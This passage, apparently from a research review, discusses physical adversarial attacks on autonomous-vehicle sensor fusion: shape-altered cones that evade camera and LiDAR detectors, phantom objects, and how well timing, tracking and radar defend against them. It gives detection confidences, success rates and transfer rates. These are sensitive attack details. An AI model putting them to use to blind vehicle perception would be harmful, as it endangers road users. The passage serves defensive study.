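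Distance gives the defender a better opportunity. A version of the cone trained for several viewing angles reduced BEVFormer's average confidence to 0.07 at 6.5 metres, but at 10 metres it was still 0.60. An approaching car would therefore often detect the cone and then lose it. A tracker could keep the cone in its map until the sensors confirmed the place was empty. The fusion networks did not provide this early detection. DeepInteraction's confidence stayed at or below about 0.05 at every distance tested from 5 to 10 metres. BEVFusion's rose from 0.17 at 10 metres to 0.35 at 5 metres, when it may be too late to brake.

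### How much timing, tracking and radar would help

Timing is a serious obstacle for an attacker who uses separate devices. According to Khan and Hasan, the false camera and LiDAR signals have to arrive within the same fusion cycle, a window of tens of milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so both devices would also have to track it. Khan and colleagues add that projected light weakens with distance, can overexpose the image if it is too bright, and is partly blocked by filters in car cameras. A phantom in both sensors may therefore be much harder to produce than the simulation suggests.

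An altered cone or roof object avoids these difficulties. It is in the same place for both sensors whenever they take their measurements, and it needs no equipment once it is there. The difficulty of timing therefore protects against coordinated false signals, but not against an object with an altered shape.

Checking detections over time affects attacks that hide an object differently from attacks that create a phantom. Suppose a car makes 20 scans as it approaches an altered cone, and each scan has an independent 5 percent chance of detecting it. The cone would go undetected in all 20 scans only 36 percent of the time, so a car that remembered a single detection would usually notice it. A phantom would have to appear in several scans in a row. If each scan had an 85.5 percent chance of showing it and the system required three consecutive detections, the phantom would pass a given set of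 three scans 63 percent of the time.

These calculations assume that the scans fail independently, and for the altered cone they clearly do not. Cao and colleagues measured an average success rate of more than 95 percent at randomly chosen distances from 5 to 35 metres, yet in the driving simulation both models missed the cone in every frame of every run. A shape that evades detection from one position tends to evade it from the next. Acting on a single detection would also cause more false alarms in normal traffic. A check over time also needs reliable timestamps, but Cui and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that disturbs the synchronisation between sensors.

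Radar adds a measurement that doesn't depend on light or colour. It can't outvote a camera and a LiDAR that have both missed the same cone, by the 2q + 1 rule. Its detection could still keep the car from hitting the cone under the OR rule, but not in a learned backend that discards radar points with no match in the camera image.

Cao and colleagues expect radar to make the attack harder but not impossible, because an object's shape also changes its radar echo. They expect the same of extra cameras and LiDARs mounted at different points on the car. Khan and colleagues report a later result that supports this caution about radar. In 2024, Zhu, Miao and colleagues demonstrated objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once and get past checks between the sensors.

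Little is known about how any of this would work against a complete commercial car. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. Only seven attacked a fusion system, and only four of those altered more than one sensor. Of the 48, 15 included a test in the physical world. Sixteen proposed a defence that uses several sensors, often without testing whether it would stop the attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and related AI systems, also lists fragile fusion among the problems that researchers have overlooked.

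Khan and colleagues give practical reasons for the gap. Testing several sensors together requires expensive equipment, closed roads and safety drivers, and manufacturers rarely disclose how their cars combine sensor data. A complete car may also have defences that these experiments leave out, such as emergency braking based on radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues consider this and cite a 2019 report that such systems failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes in tests. They also point out that a car that stops suddenly can be hit from behind.

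Secrecy about the fusion software also hinders attackers, who would have to rely on transfer, as they do against an unknown ensemble. When Cao and colleagues tested toy cars optimised for one pair of models on the other pairs, about 75 percent of the attacks worked on average. That figure probably overstates an outsider's chances, because the four pairs contained only two camera models and two LiDAR models, so one of the two models stayed the same in two-thirds of the possible transfers.
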